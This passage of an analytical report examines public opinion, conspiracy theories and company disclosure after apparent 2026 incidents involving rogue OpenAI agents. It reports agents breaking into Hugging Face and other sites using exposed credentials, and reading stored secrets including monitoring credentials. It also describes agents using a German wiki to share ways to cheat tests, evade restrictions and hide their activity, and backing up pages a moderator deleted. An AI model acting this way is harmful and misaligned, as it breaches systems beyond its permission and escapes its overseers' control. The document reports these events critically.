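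Low trust is therefore useful for predicting who will suspect a plot after an AI incident, but much less useful for predicting what would change their minds. If long-standing differences between people produce most of the correlation, a company that raised trust by a few points should not expect a corresponding fall in conspiracy beliefs. Most of these studies also did not separate low trust from active distrust, and someone who merely lacks trust in OpenAI may not be particularly inclined to believe in a plot.

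### Predictions for AI incidents

Researchers have mostly studied conspiracy beliefs about assassinations, terrorist attacks and the pandemic, so the predictions below about AI incidents are all inferred from other kinds of events. Two of them rest on philosophical arguments and have no experimental support.

| Feature of the incident | Predicted effect on belief in a plot or a staged stunt | Basis |
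|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | More belief | Experiments with stories about political leaders |
| Secrecy | More belief | Philosophical argument |
| A machine that seems to act intentionally | Could go either way | Correlations with general conspiracy belief |
| A rich beneficiary | More belief, if people already distrust the beneficiary | Philosophical argument and surveys of trust |

If people reason as McCauley and Jacques suggest, more severe harm should make some theories about an AI incident more believable and others less. Somebody who plotted to get AI models banned would want serious harm, so serious harm is some evidence for such a plot. A company staging a stunt would want publicity but not harm serious enough to ruin it. If a staged attack would cause serious harm one time in 20 and a real loss of control six times in 20, serious harm should cut the odds of a stunt, relative to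 a loss of control, to a sixth of what they were. If people instead suspect a stunt more strongly as the damage increases, proportionality bias is the better explanation. An experiment could test this by giving participants versions of the same story about an AI incident that differ only in the amount of damage.

Secrecy is usually weak evidence of a plot, because a company facing lawsuits is likely to withhold documents whether or not it has plotted anything. If it would withhold them with probability 0.95 after a plot and 0.8 otherwise, withholding them multiplies the odds of a plot by only about 1.2. The larger effect of secrecy is to stop anyone from ruling a plot out. Keeley has argued in later work that a lack of evidence counts against a conspiracy theory when investigators have searched hard and similar searches have succeeded elsewhere. Secrecy prevents the search, so a suspicion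 that an open investigation would have ended can continue for years.

A machine that seems to act intentionally could encourage conspiracy theories or offer an alternative to them. Brotherton and French's results suggest that people who readily see human qualities in machines are also more likely to believe in conspiracies. But they may be satisfied with blaming the machine. The agents in the July attack wrote down plans and reasons, so someone looking for an intention could find one without supposing that a human ordered the attack. If so, people who see the agents as having minds should favour the loss-of-control explanation. People who think software cannot have intentions, but feel sure that somebody intended the attack, should be more inclined to suspect a human.

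A conspiracy theory needs a motive, and a rich beneficiary supplies one. The German philosopher Karl Hepfer adds that the plot must make sense as a way of achieving the conspirators' goals. But a motive rarely identifies a culprit. In the Kennedy assassination, suspects with plausible motives ranged from the Mafia to Fidel Castro, and at most a few of them could have been involved. A dramatic AI incident can benefit the company that built the model, its competitors, security firms and campaigners for stricter laws. With so many possible suspects, people will probably choose the one they already distrust. In the United States that would often be the AI company, since most Americans already suspected such companies of seeking power.

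## What people said after the incidents of 2026

In most experiments on blame and suspicion, researchers tell participants what happened and then ask for a judgement. Outside the laboratory, many people never hear about the incident. A fairly small number of journalists, security experts and social media users argued about the Hugging Face break-in in detail, while pollsters mostly asked the public broader questions about AI. The predictions therefore have to be compared with detailed opinions from an unrepresentative group and general opinions from representative samples.

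### Many people had not heard of it

The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups on AI risk with conservative and liberal men and women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to a message to show how they felt about each part of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants had not heard of the break-in, although the second round took place three to four weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

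In the first round, the message was that participants should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Many participants were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible. They compared the story to films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Conservatives grudgingly accepted some regulation, though they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

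This fits the idea that people who distrust a source learn little from its warnings but can still learn from an event. However, Engagious also changed the script in other ways between the rounds. The second version admitted that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the more persuasive argument that AI is dehumanising. To measure the effect of the break-in, Engagious would have needed another group to hear the new script without it. Focus groups are also too small and too carefully selected to represent the public.

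Engagious does not say who paid for the work. The client was probably an organisation that campaigns for AI safety laws, because the messages argued for regulation and the summary recommends a sequence of arguments for winning people over. That is a reason for caution about how persuasive the story was, but less reason to doubt that most participants had not heard of the break-in, since they had not heard any of the messages before the session. The groups also cannot show whether people would have believed OpenAI's own announcement, because they heard the story from a narrator who presented it as fact.

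Some AI incidents do reach most people. In May 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) described an earlier incident connected with Elon Musk and asked respondents how they felt about it. Only 13% said they had not heard of it. The most common reaction was outrage, at 34%, and many people blamed Musk personally. Actual awareness may have been lower, since people who first learned of the incident from the question could have reacted to it instead of saying they had not heard of it. Even so, an incident with a famous person to blame seems to have reached far more people than one that involved a benchmark, a message board and a company few people knew.

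### What the national polls measured

No published representative poll appears to have asked who was to blame for the break-in, or whether people believed OpenAI's account of it. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,559 adult US citizens between 25 and 27 July, only days after the announcement, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. This result is useful only as background, because respondents could have held that view without knowing about the Hugging Face incident.

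A poll for the news site Politico asked about the motives of people who warn about AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the polling company Public First questioned 2,064 American adults between 13 and 15 September. About half thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought such statements were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

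Distrust of AI leaders is much more common than the belief that their warnings are advertising. In the Quinnipiac poll two weeks later, 74% had little or no trust in these leaders. Even if everyone who called the warnings marketing were in that group, they would make up only about a third of it. If the two polls describe the same public, at least 24% of Americans distrust the leaders but think they are sincere about the danger (74 + 50 − 100). These views are compatible, since someone can think that Altman is sincerely worried about AI and also that he is reckless to keep building it.

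People can also fear AI without believing the executives. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, so at least about one in eight respondents saw such a risk but did not say that the executives believed their own warnings. The question was about human extinction, though, and a respondent might dismiss warnings of extinction as marketing while accepting that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

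The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked what worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. This doesn't show that most people think misuse caused the events of July, because the question was about the future. Somebody who knows that no human ordered the break-in can still be more afraid of terrorists. Respondents also had to pick one danger. When CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked about similar dangers in September, most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

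There is little sign that the incidents changed opinion about AI in general. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in late June, before the break-in, 52% of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in 2023. The belief that AI is developing too fast was also steady after the announcement. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% held it in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, almost the same as YouGov's figure from July.

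Two other results look more like a reaction to the incidents, but neither can be tied to them. NewsRadio 740 KTRH's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) describes an October survey of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure systems or be used to do so. Without an earlier survey that asked the same question, we can't tell how many would have said so in June. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% by August 2026, but much besides the incidents happened over that period.

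### The publicity-stunt explanation

Within days, some people suspected that OpenAI was advertising. Platformer's author received many hostile replies on the social network Bluesky after he posted about the company's agents. One user, Coffee Indiana, wrote, "This is basically a marketing pitch for their models." The user reasoned that OpenAI depends on investors and was telling them it had a secret, extremely powerful model. Platformer classed this reply under the theory that the attack was a marketing stunt, although the user had not said that OpenAI arranged it.

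Some people with more expertise also saw a sales pitch. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, accused OpenAI of using scare tactics to manipulate public opinion. He quoted John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who had pointed out that in 2019 OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release and then received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Thickstun summarised the pattern as "loudly proclaim how dangerous AI is, and investors will hear how powerful it is." The order of events doesn't prove that the warning brought in the money, but it gives people a reason to be suspicious of later warnings.

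Straight Arrow reports that Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer of the software company Box, found the public relations "a little too clean". She thought OpenAI got to show off a frightening capability while appearing to be the responsible adult, and Hugging Face got to champion openness and become a prominent customer. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who called the announcement PR first, added that if he had committed a hacking felony, he would have had lawyers write the press release. But neither claimed the attack was fake. Hutchins thought the real story was that OpenAI had been reckless to run the models with fewer safeguards in a badly sealed environment without watching them closely enough.

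These critics were mostly defending the weaker version of the explanation, that OpenAI gained something by presenting a security failure as proof of how capable its models are. Platformer doubted that this benefit could outweigh the risk of having a model that nobody can control. That is a good reply to the idea that OpenAI wanted the break-in, but it doesn't really answer Ceylan. When OpenAI wrote its announcement, the break-in had already happened, and describing it in a flattering way carried little further risk. Platformer also discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and has its own interest in how people see the dangers of AI. Readers can check most of the writer's arguments against public facts, so the disclosure matters more for judging his general attitude than for judging those arguments.

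### The evidence against staging

Hugging Face reported the attack five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. A sceptic could answer that Hugging Face also had something to gain, because it benefits when freely downloadable models are popular. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, by a blogger who supports a slowdown in AI development, makes this point. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, shared comments that praised a Chinese open model for its "heroic stand" against OpenAI's agents, although the model only helped to analyse the records after the agents had taken what they wanted, and did not identify the attacker.

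Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, exaggerated somewhat about the defence, but that doesn't suggest that his company helped to invent the attack. The attack was embarrassing for a company that other developers trust with their data. Delangue also publicly asked OpenAI for $100 million and full transparency, and an accomplice would have had good reason not to ask for transparency.

The outside investigators found no human order behind the attack, but this will not persuade somebody who thinks OpenAI forged the transcripts. Outsiders can more easily verify the harm to OpenAI. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the individual attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Because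 stunts can go badly wrong, this harm is evidence against a staged attack only if the company could have foreseen it. But anyone planning to break into a business partner's servers would foresee trouble with the law.

Inventing the attack as marketing would also have led people to ask why OpenAI had not stopped work on the model. Platformer notes that the company's safety framework requires it to halt further development of a model that reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability until it has suitable safeguards. The attack seemed to fit the framework's description of that level.

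Altman said in an interview that OpenAI had paused training after the break-in. Astral Codex Ten treats this as evidence against the marketing theory, because a company would not invent an incident that forced it to delay its products. The blogger adds that he would admit he was wrong if OpenAI turned out to have needed the pause anyway for technical reasons. His argument depends on Altman's word, so it should carry little weight with people who distrust Altman. OpenAI's statement that it had deactivated the research model should carry little weight with them for the same reason.

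Later discoveries provide better evidence, because they did not come from the company. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reports that outside researchers found attacks OpenAI had not disclosed, including some on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. OpenAI would hardly have left these out if it had wanted to advertise its agents' hacking skill, but it could easily have done so if it had lost track of the agents or was embarrassed by them.

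The same discoveries bear on the charge of exaggeration. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) raised both possibilities. If OpenAI had exaggerated, later evidence should have made the incident look smaller, but it made the incident look larger. OpenAI later reported that its models had also used exposed login details to get into four accounts on other services, and in September outsiders found still more. The announcement may have sounded like advertising, but if anything it understated what the agents had done. On this evidence, staging is very unlikely, though the criticism of OpenAI's tone is fair.

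### Was it a "psy-op"?

"Psy-op" is short for psychological operation, a campaign to manipulate what people believe. Calling the break-in a psy-op implies a hidden plot. The suspects would usually be the large AI companies, and their motive would be to bring about regulation that hurts smaller competitors. Bolt (2026), in *AI Experts Say That the ‘Rogue AI’ Scare Was Overblown*, published in the conservative outlet Townhall, came close to this explanation by presenting the fear of rogue AI as exaggerated and the biggest companies as likely to benefit from regulation.

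There is some evidence for the motive. A week after OpenAI's announcement, its corporate account endorsed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for international work on ways to "pace" AI development. Astral Codex Ten mentions a rumour that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the letter, with safety organisations as figureheads, and gives it about a 30% chance of being true. The rumour is a conspiracy theory on the neutral definition, and the blogger treated it as a particularist would, by estimating how likely this particular theory was. It is far more plausible than a staged attack, because a few people could have kept the secret without breaking any law. But if the rumour were true, it would show only that the companies took advantage of the break-in.

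The companies' behaviour also doesn't fit a plot against open models very well, because a company plotting for a ban would not normally sign a public letter against one. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia formed an alliance to build open security tools. Many of them had just signed a letter urging the government not to ban open models, and OpenAI and Google added their names after it came out. Someone who believes in the plot could still point out that Anthropic did not sign, or that OpenAI had reportedly lobbied for limits on Chinese open models, as Platformer notes.

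Almost everyone with an interest in AI policy used the break-in to make their case. Supporters of open models cited it as proof that defenders need such models, and Engagious turned it into a script for regulation. People who notice that the story comes from someone with a purpose have a good reason to check it. But that purpose is not enough to show that the story is a plot, since people can openly use a true story for political ends.

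### Can a program without intentions be a danger?

Other replies to Platformer accepted that the agents had attacked Hugging Face but said this was nothing to worry about. A user called Archer argued that it is a mistake to see intent in statistical text generation, and that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action." *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar belief before the break-in, when 41.5% of Americans agreed that generative AI tools can only do what humans tell them to do.

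Archer may be right that the agents had no intentions, though philosophers have not settled that question. But agents without intentions can still do harm. A virus has no intentions either, and people still take precautions against it. Platformer points out that a company whose data is being stolen will not much care whether the thief is sentient. A lack of intentions could even make an attacker more dangerous in one respect, because the law deters people partly by threatening to punish them, and that threat does not work on a program that wants nothing.

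The claim about the prompt is wrong about July, because the test instructions limited the agents to the intended flaw. Astral Codex Ten points out that the agents may still have done what their training had rewarded. Another Bluesky user, Geoff, said the models had simply learned from hacker stories and science fiction. Platformer said this might be partly true but was no comfort, since it would mean that fiction about dangerous AI can help produce dangerous AI.

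These critics reasonably worry that talk of an AI's motives can distract people from the company that built it. Bolt (2026), in *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure*, blamed human error, and Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to look at management's decisions. They write for quite different audiences, so the negligence explanation seems to appeal across politics. People can accept it without believing that the agents were harmless.

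### Social media and public opinion

Platformer's column is good evidence that some people dismissed the break-in and of how they argued for that view. It doesn't show how many people agreed, or that educated people generally did, because the people who reply to a journalist on Bluesky are not a representative sample and the columnist chose which replies to quote.

The Politico poll gives a rough idea of how common the marketing theory is. If 26% of American adults think warnings of extinction are marketing, that is about 70 million people. Many of them might say the same of the break-in, but others might not, because the break-in, unlike a warning, had a victim. There is no comparable figure for the psy-op reading. Eom and colleagues' result suggests that a belief behind the "no intentions" argument, that AI only follows instructions, is more common than the marketing theory. But someone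 can hold that belief without thinking AI is safe, since people can give it terrible instructions.

The most outspoken people on the other side were no more representative. Delangue called it "mind-blowing" that the attack had happened autonomously, and Perrigo reports that many people took it as a sign of worse to come. Most people who argued in public worked in AI, security or journalism, or followed these subjects closely. The participants in Engagious' groups were probably more typical, and most of them had no opinion until somebody told them the story.

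### How the predictions did

The table compares the main predictions from research on trust, blame and conspiracy belief with what happened. "Not tested" means no published survey or experiment about the incidents measured the predicted outcome.

| Prediction | Result | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People who distrust AI companies see their alarming statements as advertising | Failed as a general rule | 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders, but only 26% called their warnings marketing |
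| Suspicion of a stunt falls mainly on a rich party that people already distrust | Held among commentators, not tested among the public | Most critics accused OpenAI, and few accused Hugging Face |
| An event persuades distrustful people more than a company's warnings do | Some support | Engagious' second round, with small groups and several changes to the script |
| Blaming the agents does not reduce blame for the company | Not tested | No poll on blame |
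| Ignored warnings increase blame for the company | Not tested | No poll on blame |
| People put little blame on any individual | Not tested for OpenAI | Many of Slingshot Strategies' respondents blamed Musk for an earlier incident |
| One company's incident makes people expect the same from others | Not tested | 73% saw a high risk of hacking by AI, but there is no earlier figure |
| Severe harm and secrecy increase belief in a plot | Not tested | Nobody compared similar incidents that differed in harm or secrecy |

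The prediction about trust applied only to people who doubt a company's honesty, and the results contradict a crude version of it. The results make sense if many Americans mainly doubt AI leaders' competence or their concern for other people. To confirm this, a pollster would have to ask the same people why they distrust the leaders and what they think of the warnings.

The prediction about individuals may need an exception for famous executives. Experiments on blame usually describe an unnamed company with no well-known leader, whereas many Americans already have an opinion of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. When Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation, he named Altman alongside OpenAI. The public doesn't know which staff let the test continue in June, so if people blame anyone at OpenAI by name, they will probably blame Altman, regardless of what he knew about the alarm.

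## How an incident is disclosed, and what that does to belief

People can judge an incident only by the facts they have, and in 2026 the facts came out in pieces over three months. Companies volunteered some, while reporters and outside researchers uncovered others. Who reveals a fact first also affects what people learn about the company.

### From an unknown attacker to a confession

Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. It said it did not know which model was behind the attack and had not finished checking whether customers' data was affected. It apologised to its users and advised them to replace their access tokens. A distrustful reader could reasonably wonder whether the theft was larger than Hugging Face admitted, but had little reason to doubt that a theft had occurred and no basis for naming a culprit.

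OpenAI named itself five days later, in a post whose headline described the two companies as partners in addressing a security incident. Readers learned only from the text that one partner's models had attacked the other. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true, but the statement gave no date, so readers could think the team had caught the attack in progress. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI also left out how long the agents had access and what data they had reached.

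The two companies seemed to disagree about how the agents got in. OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset that ran code on its servers. These turned out to be parts of one attack, in which the agents used exposed credentials to upload the dataset. In July, a reader who noticed the mismatch could reasonably conclude that both accounts were incomplete. The mismatch was also weak evidence against staging, since two companies inventing a story together would probably have told the same one.

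Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported on 25 July that OpenAI had not realised its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face published its notice, and that by the time OpenAI got in touch about it, Hugging Face had called the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were. A month later, OpenAI's own report confirmed the central claim. It also revealed, as Forlini notes, that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A distrustful reader could fairly conclude that OpenAI's first statement had left out the unflattering part, and that a vague denial from the company was weak evidence against a specific report.

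OpenAI had called the more capable of the two models "pre-release", which sounds like a product on its way to market. On 28 July it added that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. This slightly weakened the publicity-stunt explanation, because there was no forthcoming product to advertise, although the attack could still have advertised the company's research.

The reports of 26 August contained more admissions that OpenAI had little reason to invent. Axios reported that the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Even someone who distrusted OpenAI could accept these admissions, because they were specific and embarrassing.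 But they mostly concerned one episode, so they were poor evidence of what the company's agents had done elsewhere.

### The German wiki

Nine days later, people learned of another episode from Reuters. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German site for programmers, and turned it into a message board. Starting in May, the agents made more than 15,000 edits, sharing ways to cheat on tests, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting their pages in June, they created backups.

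The researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the pages in late August while searching the internet for signs of stray AI agents. According to their account, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, they asked the AI model Kimi K3 what kinds of website let visitors post text just by requesting a web address, and its list included early wikis. The evidence linking the pages to OpenAI was circumstantial but strong. About half of the agents had given themselves names that suggested a connection, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards.

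The defaced wiki would have been a fairly minor story if OpenAI had disclosed it. Instead, two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet, so they may well have known when the company published its report on 26 August. OpenAI replied that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in that report. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why the company published nothing elsewhere. Four people also said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, which left open whether anyone else had.

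OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, the company did not say when it had found out. It argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour and promised to publish a framework within weeks. There was indeed no agreed standard, but two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the July break-in whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

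From then on, a distrustful reader could reasonably stop taking OpenAI's silence as a sign that nothing had happened. Fortune (2026) reported that more affected sites came to light within days, again found by independent researchers.

### Medicare and the 19 cases

In another incident, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, but the government did not hear of it until September. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may have failed to notice the breach for most of that time, which would be a reason to doubt its ability, or it may have noticed and not told the government, which would be a reason to doubt its honesty. A distrustful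 reader could reasonably hold the delay against the company without knowing which was true.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Someone who distrusts OpenAI could see this as a company catching up after reporters exposed it, while a more generous reader could see a new policy of openness. If the policy has changed, OpenAI should publish new cases within weeks and before outsiders find them. It would also help to know whether so few of the 19 were recent because OpenAI's new safeguards worked or because later cases had not yet come out.

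### Telling bad news first

"Stealing thunder" means revealing bad news about yourself before somebody else does. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), in *Stealing thunder*, ran an experiment in which either an organisation or another party revealed the organisation's crisis. Participants found the organisation more credible when it revealed the crisis itself, and those who found it more credible thought the crisis was less severe.

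Trial lawyers also use the tactic of revealing damaging evidence before the other side does. In *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that this reduced the harm the evidence did to a defendant with mock jurors. The jurors apparently reinterpreted the evidence as less serious. In a second experiment, the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer pointed out that the defence was using it.

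In July, critics called OpenAI's announcement public relations. People who suspect advertising will give the company little credit for admitting that its models are alarmingly capable. They should give it more credit for admitting that its staff let the tests continue after the June alarm, because that admission doesn't make the company look impressive. Researchers could test this by showing each participant one of the two admissions and asking how much they trust the company.

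It is also unclear how far OpenAI's disclosures pre-empted those of others. OpenAI named itself before anyone else did, but Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of one of OpenAI's servers and might soon have named the company. Reuters reported the wiki incident before OpenAI disclosed it.

### Matching the response to the blame

In *Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis*, Coombs (2007) advises organisations to choose a response according to how responsible people will think they are. An organisation that is the victim of a false rumour can deny it. After an accident, such as an equipment failure, it can explain that it did not intend the harm or could not control what happened. If the crisis was preventable, it should apologise or compensate people. People hold an organisation more responsible if it has had similar crises or has a bad reputation, so it may have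 to respond to an accident as if it had been preventable. Coombs thinks an organisation's first duty in any crisis is to tell people how to protect themselves.

Later research supports only part of this advice. In an experiment reported in *Restoring reputations in times of crisis*, Claeys, Cauberghe and Vyncke (2010) varied the kind of crisis and the response. Preventable crises did the most damage, and apologetic responses restored reputations best. But the benefit of a response did not depend significantly on whether it matched the crisis.

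OpenAI should have apologised. Its post of 21 July contained no apology, although the victim of the attack had already apologised to its own users. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. It admitted fault only in the accompanying blog post, where it wrote that they "should have". People who suspect a stunt may dismiss any apology as part of it, but a response that costs the company a lot of money is harder to dismiss.

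### Admitting what is not known

Companies may fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, on how much admitting uncertainty reduces trust. The 5,780 participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw a single estimate, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read that the true figure might be higher or lower. The range had hardly any effect on trust in the number or its source, while the verbal statement reduced trust slightly. People's existing views on the subject did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

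The sources in those texts had little to gain from the figures. Two other studies tested messages about more contentious subjects. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr and colleagues (2022) gave British participants either a persuasive text or a balanced one about COVID-19 vaccines or nuclear power. The balanced text covered risks and uncertainties, and people who started with neutral or negative views found it more trustworthy. Petersen and colleagues (2021) studied more than 13,000 Americans and Danes in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. Openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make them more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief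 in conspiracy theories.

Candour therefore seems to help with wary audiences. It may help less when the speaker seems to gain from the bad news, as an AI company might, unlike the promoters of a vaccine.

The way a company admits uncertainty probably matters too. Hugging Face listed specific things it did not know. A week later, Forlini reports, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered journalists' questions by saying that the company was still investigating. A distrustful listener can't tell such an answer from an evasion. OpenAI could have given a date by which it expected to know more and a rough range for the number of agents involved. Van der Bles and colleagues' results suggest that giving a range would have reduced trust in it only slightly.

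### Can a conversation with an AI reduce suspicion?

Even a good statement may not change the mind of someone who already suspects a plot. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested conversations instead in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited Americans with conspiratorial beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). Each experiment took place within 11 days of the event. Some participants discussed their theory with a language model instructed to talk them out of it. Others read a list of 15 facts with sources, or argued with the model about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

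| How much further belief fell after the conversation about the theory (scale of 0 to 100) | Trump | Kirk |
|---|---|---|
| Than after a chat about pets | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Than after reading the list of facts | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |

Judging by the differences between the rows, the list reduced belief by only about one point more than the chat about pets. This is discouraging for companies, because many incident statements are lists of facts. The conversations averaged about seven minutes. Because so little was known about Trump's attacker, the model relied less on facts than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more on urging caution and recommending credible sources.

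Participants' average conspiracy belief fell only seven points after the conversation, from about 64, so the typical participant still leaned towards a conspiracy. The conversations did not increase trust in the official explanation of the Trump attempt. Two months later, participants who had discussed their theory were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, however, the conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later church shooting. In 34 conversations, the model's responses included the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered.

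*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigated why such conversations work, using conspiracy theories that participants chose themselves. In the first of two experiments, with 1,290 people, the standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning, the reduction was only 3.8 points. Nothing else they changed made a clear difference, including warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so it may have missed smaller ones. In the second experiment, a single written message tailored to the person's reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something else. A company could therefore probably reduce suspicion much more by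 answering the particular reasons people give for it than by publishing a list of facts, and a human could write the answers.

AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when told to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when told to argue against it. The standard version had effects of about the same size. Participants said the model gave them more new information and was more collaborative when it argued for the theory. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase to 4.6 points and left the reduction at 11.0. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused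 to promote the theories. When a model corrected the false claims after the first experiment, belief fell below its starting level.

### When AI is the accused

None of these experiments asked an AI to defend itself or its maker. The nearest evidence is how the results varied with trust in AI. Across three experiments, the conversations worked better on people who trusted AI more, but they still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below average). So people do not need to trust an AI much to learn from it, at least when it has no obvious stake in the subject, as was the case here. ChatGPT would have a stake in explaining that OpenAI did not stage the break-in, as a company spokesman would.

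A model from another company would only partly avoid that problem. A competitor may benefit from making OpenAI look reckless, and people who think the whole industry exaggerates the danger of AI will suspect every model. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to discuss the break-in with OpenAI's model, a competitor's model or a human, and giving all three the same facts.

A greater problem is that the facts come mostly from the accused company. Someone who suspected in late August that OpenAI was hiding another incident believed a conspiracy theory under the neutral definition, and if Reuters' sources are right, the theory was true. A model told to talk this person out of it could have honestly said that there was no public evidence and recommended waiting for reliable sources. Those arguments worked after the attempt on Trump's life, but here they might have weakened a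 correct belief. Costello, Rabb and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding conspiracies may be real, and hope that the conversations would fail in those cases if evidence of the conspiracy is available, but in August no such evidence was available.

An AI could more safely help people navigate long technical reports. It should be told to answer questions, quote the documents and point out what they leave unanswered, rather than to reduce suspicion. Readers could then check its answers against the documents, whatever they thought of its maker.

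### What companies have to report

Three laws could require companies to report such incidents, and one of them is not yet in force.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What companies must report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm, certain incidents that cause death or injury, and some cases of models deceiving their developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 |
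| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours | No automatic publication of individual reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | No automatic publication of individual reports |

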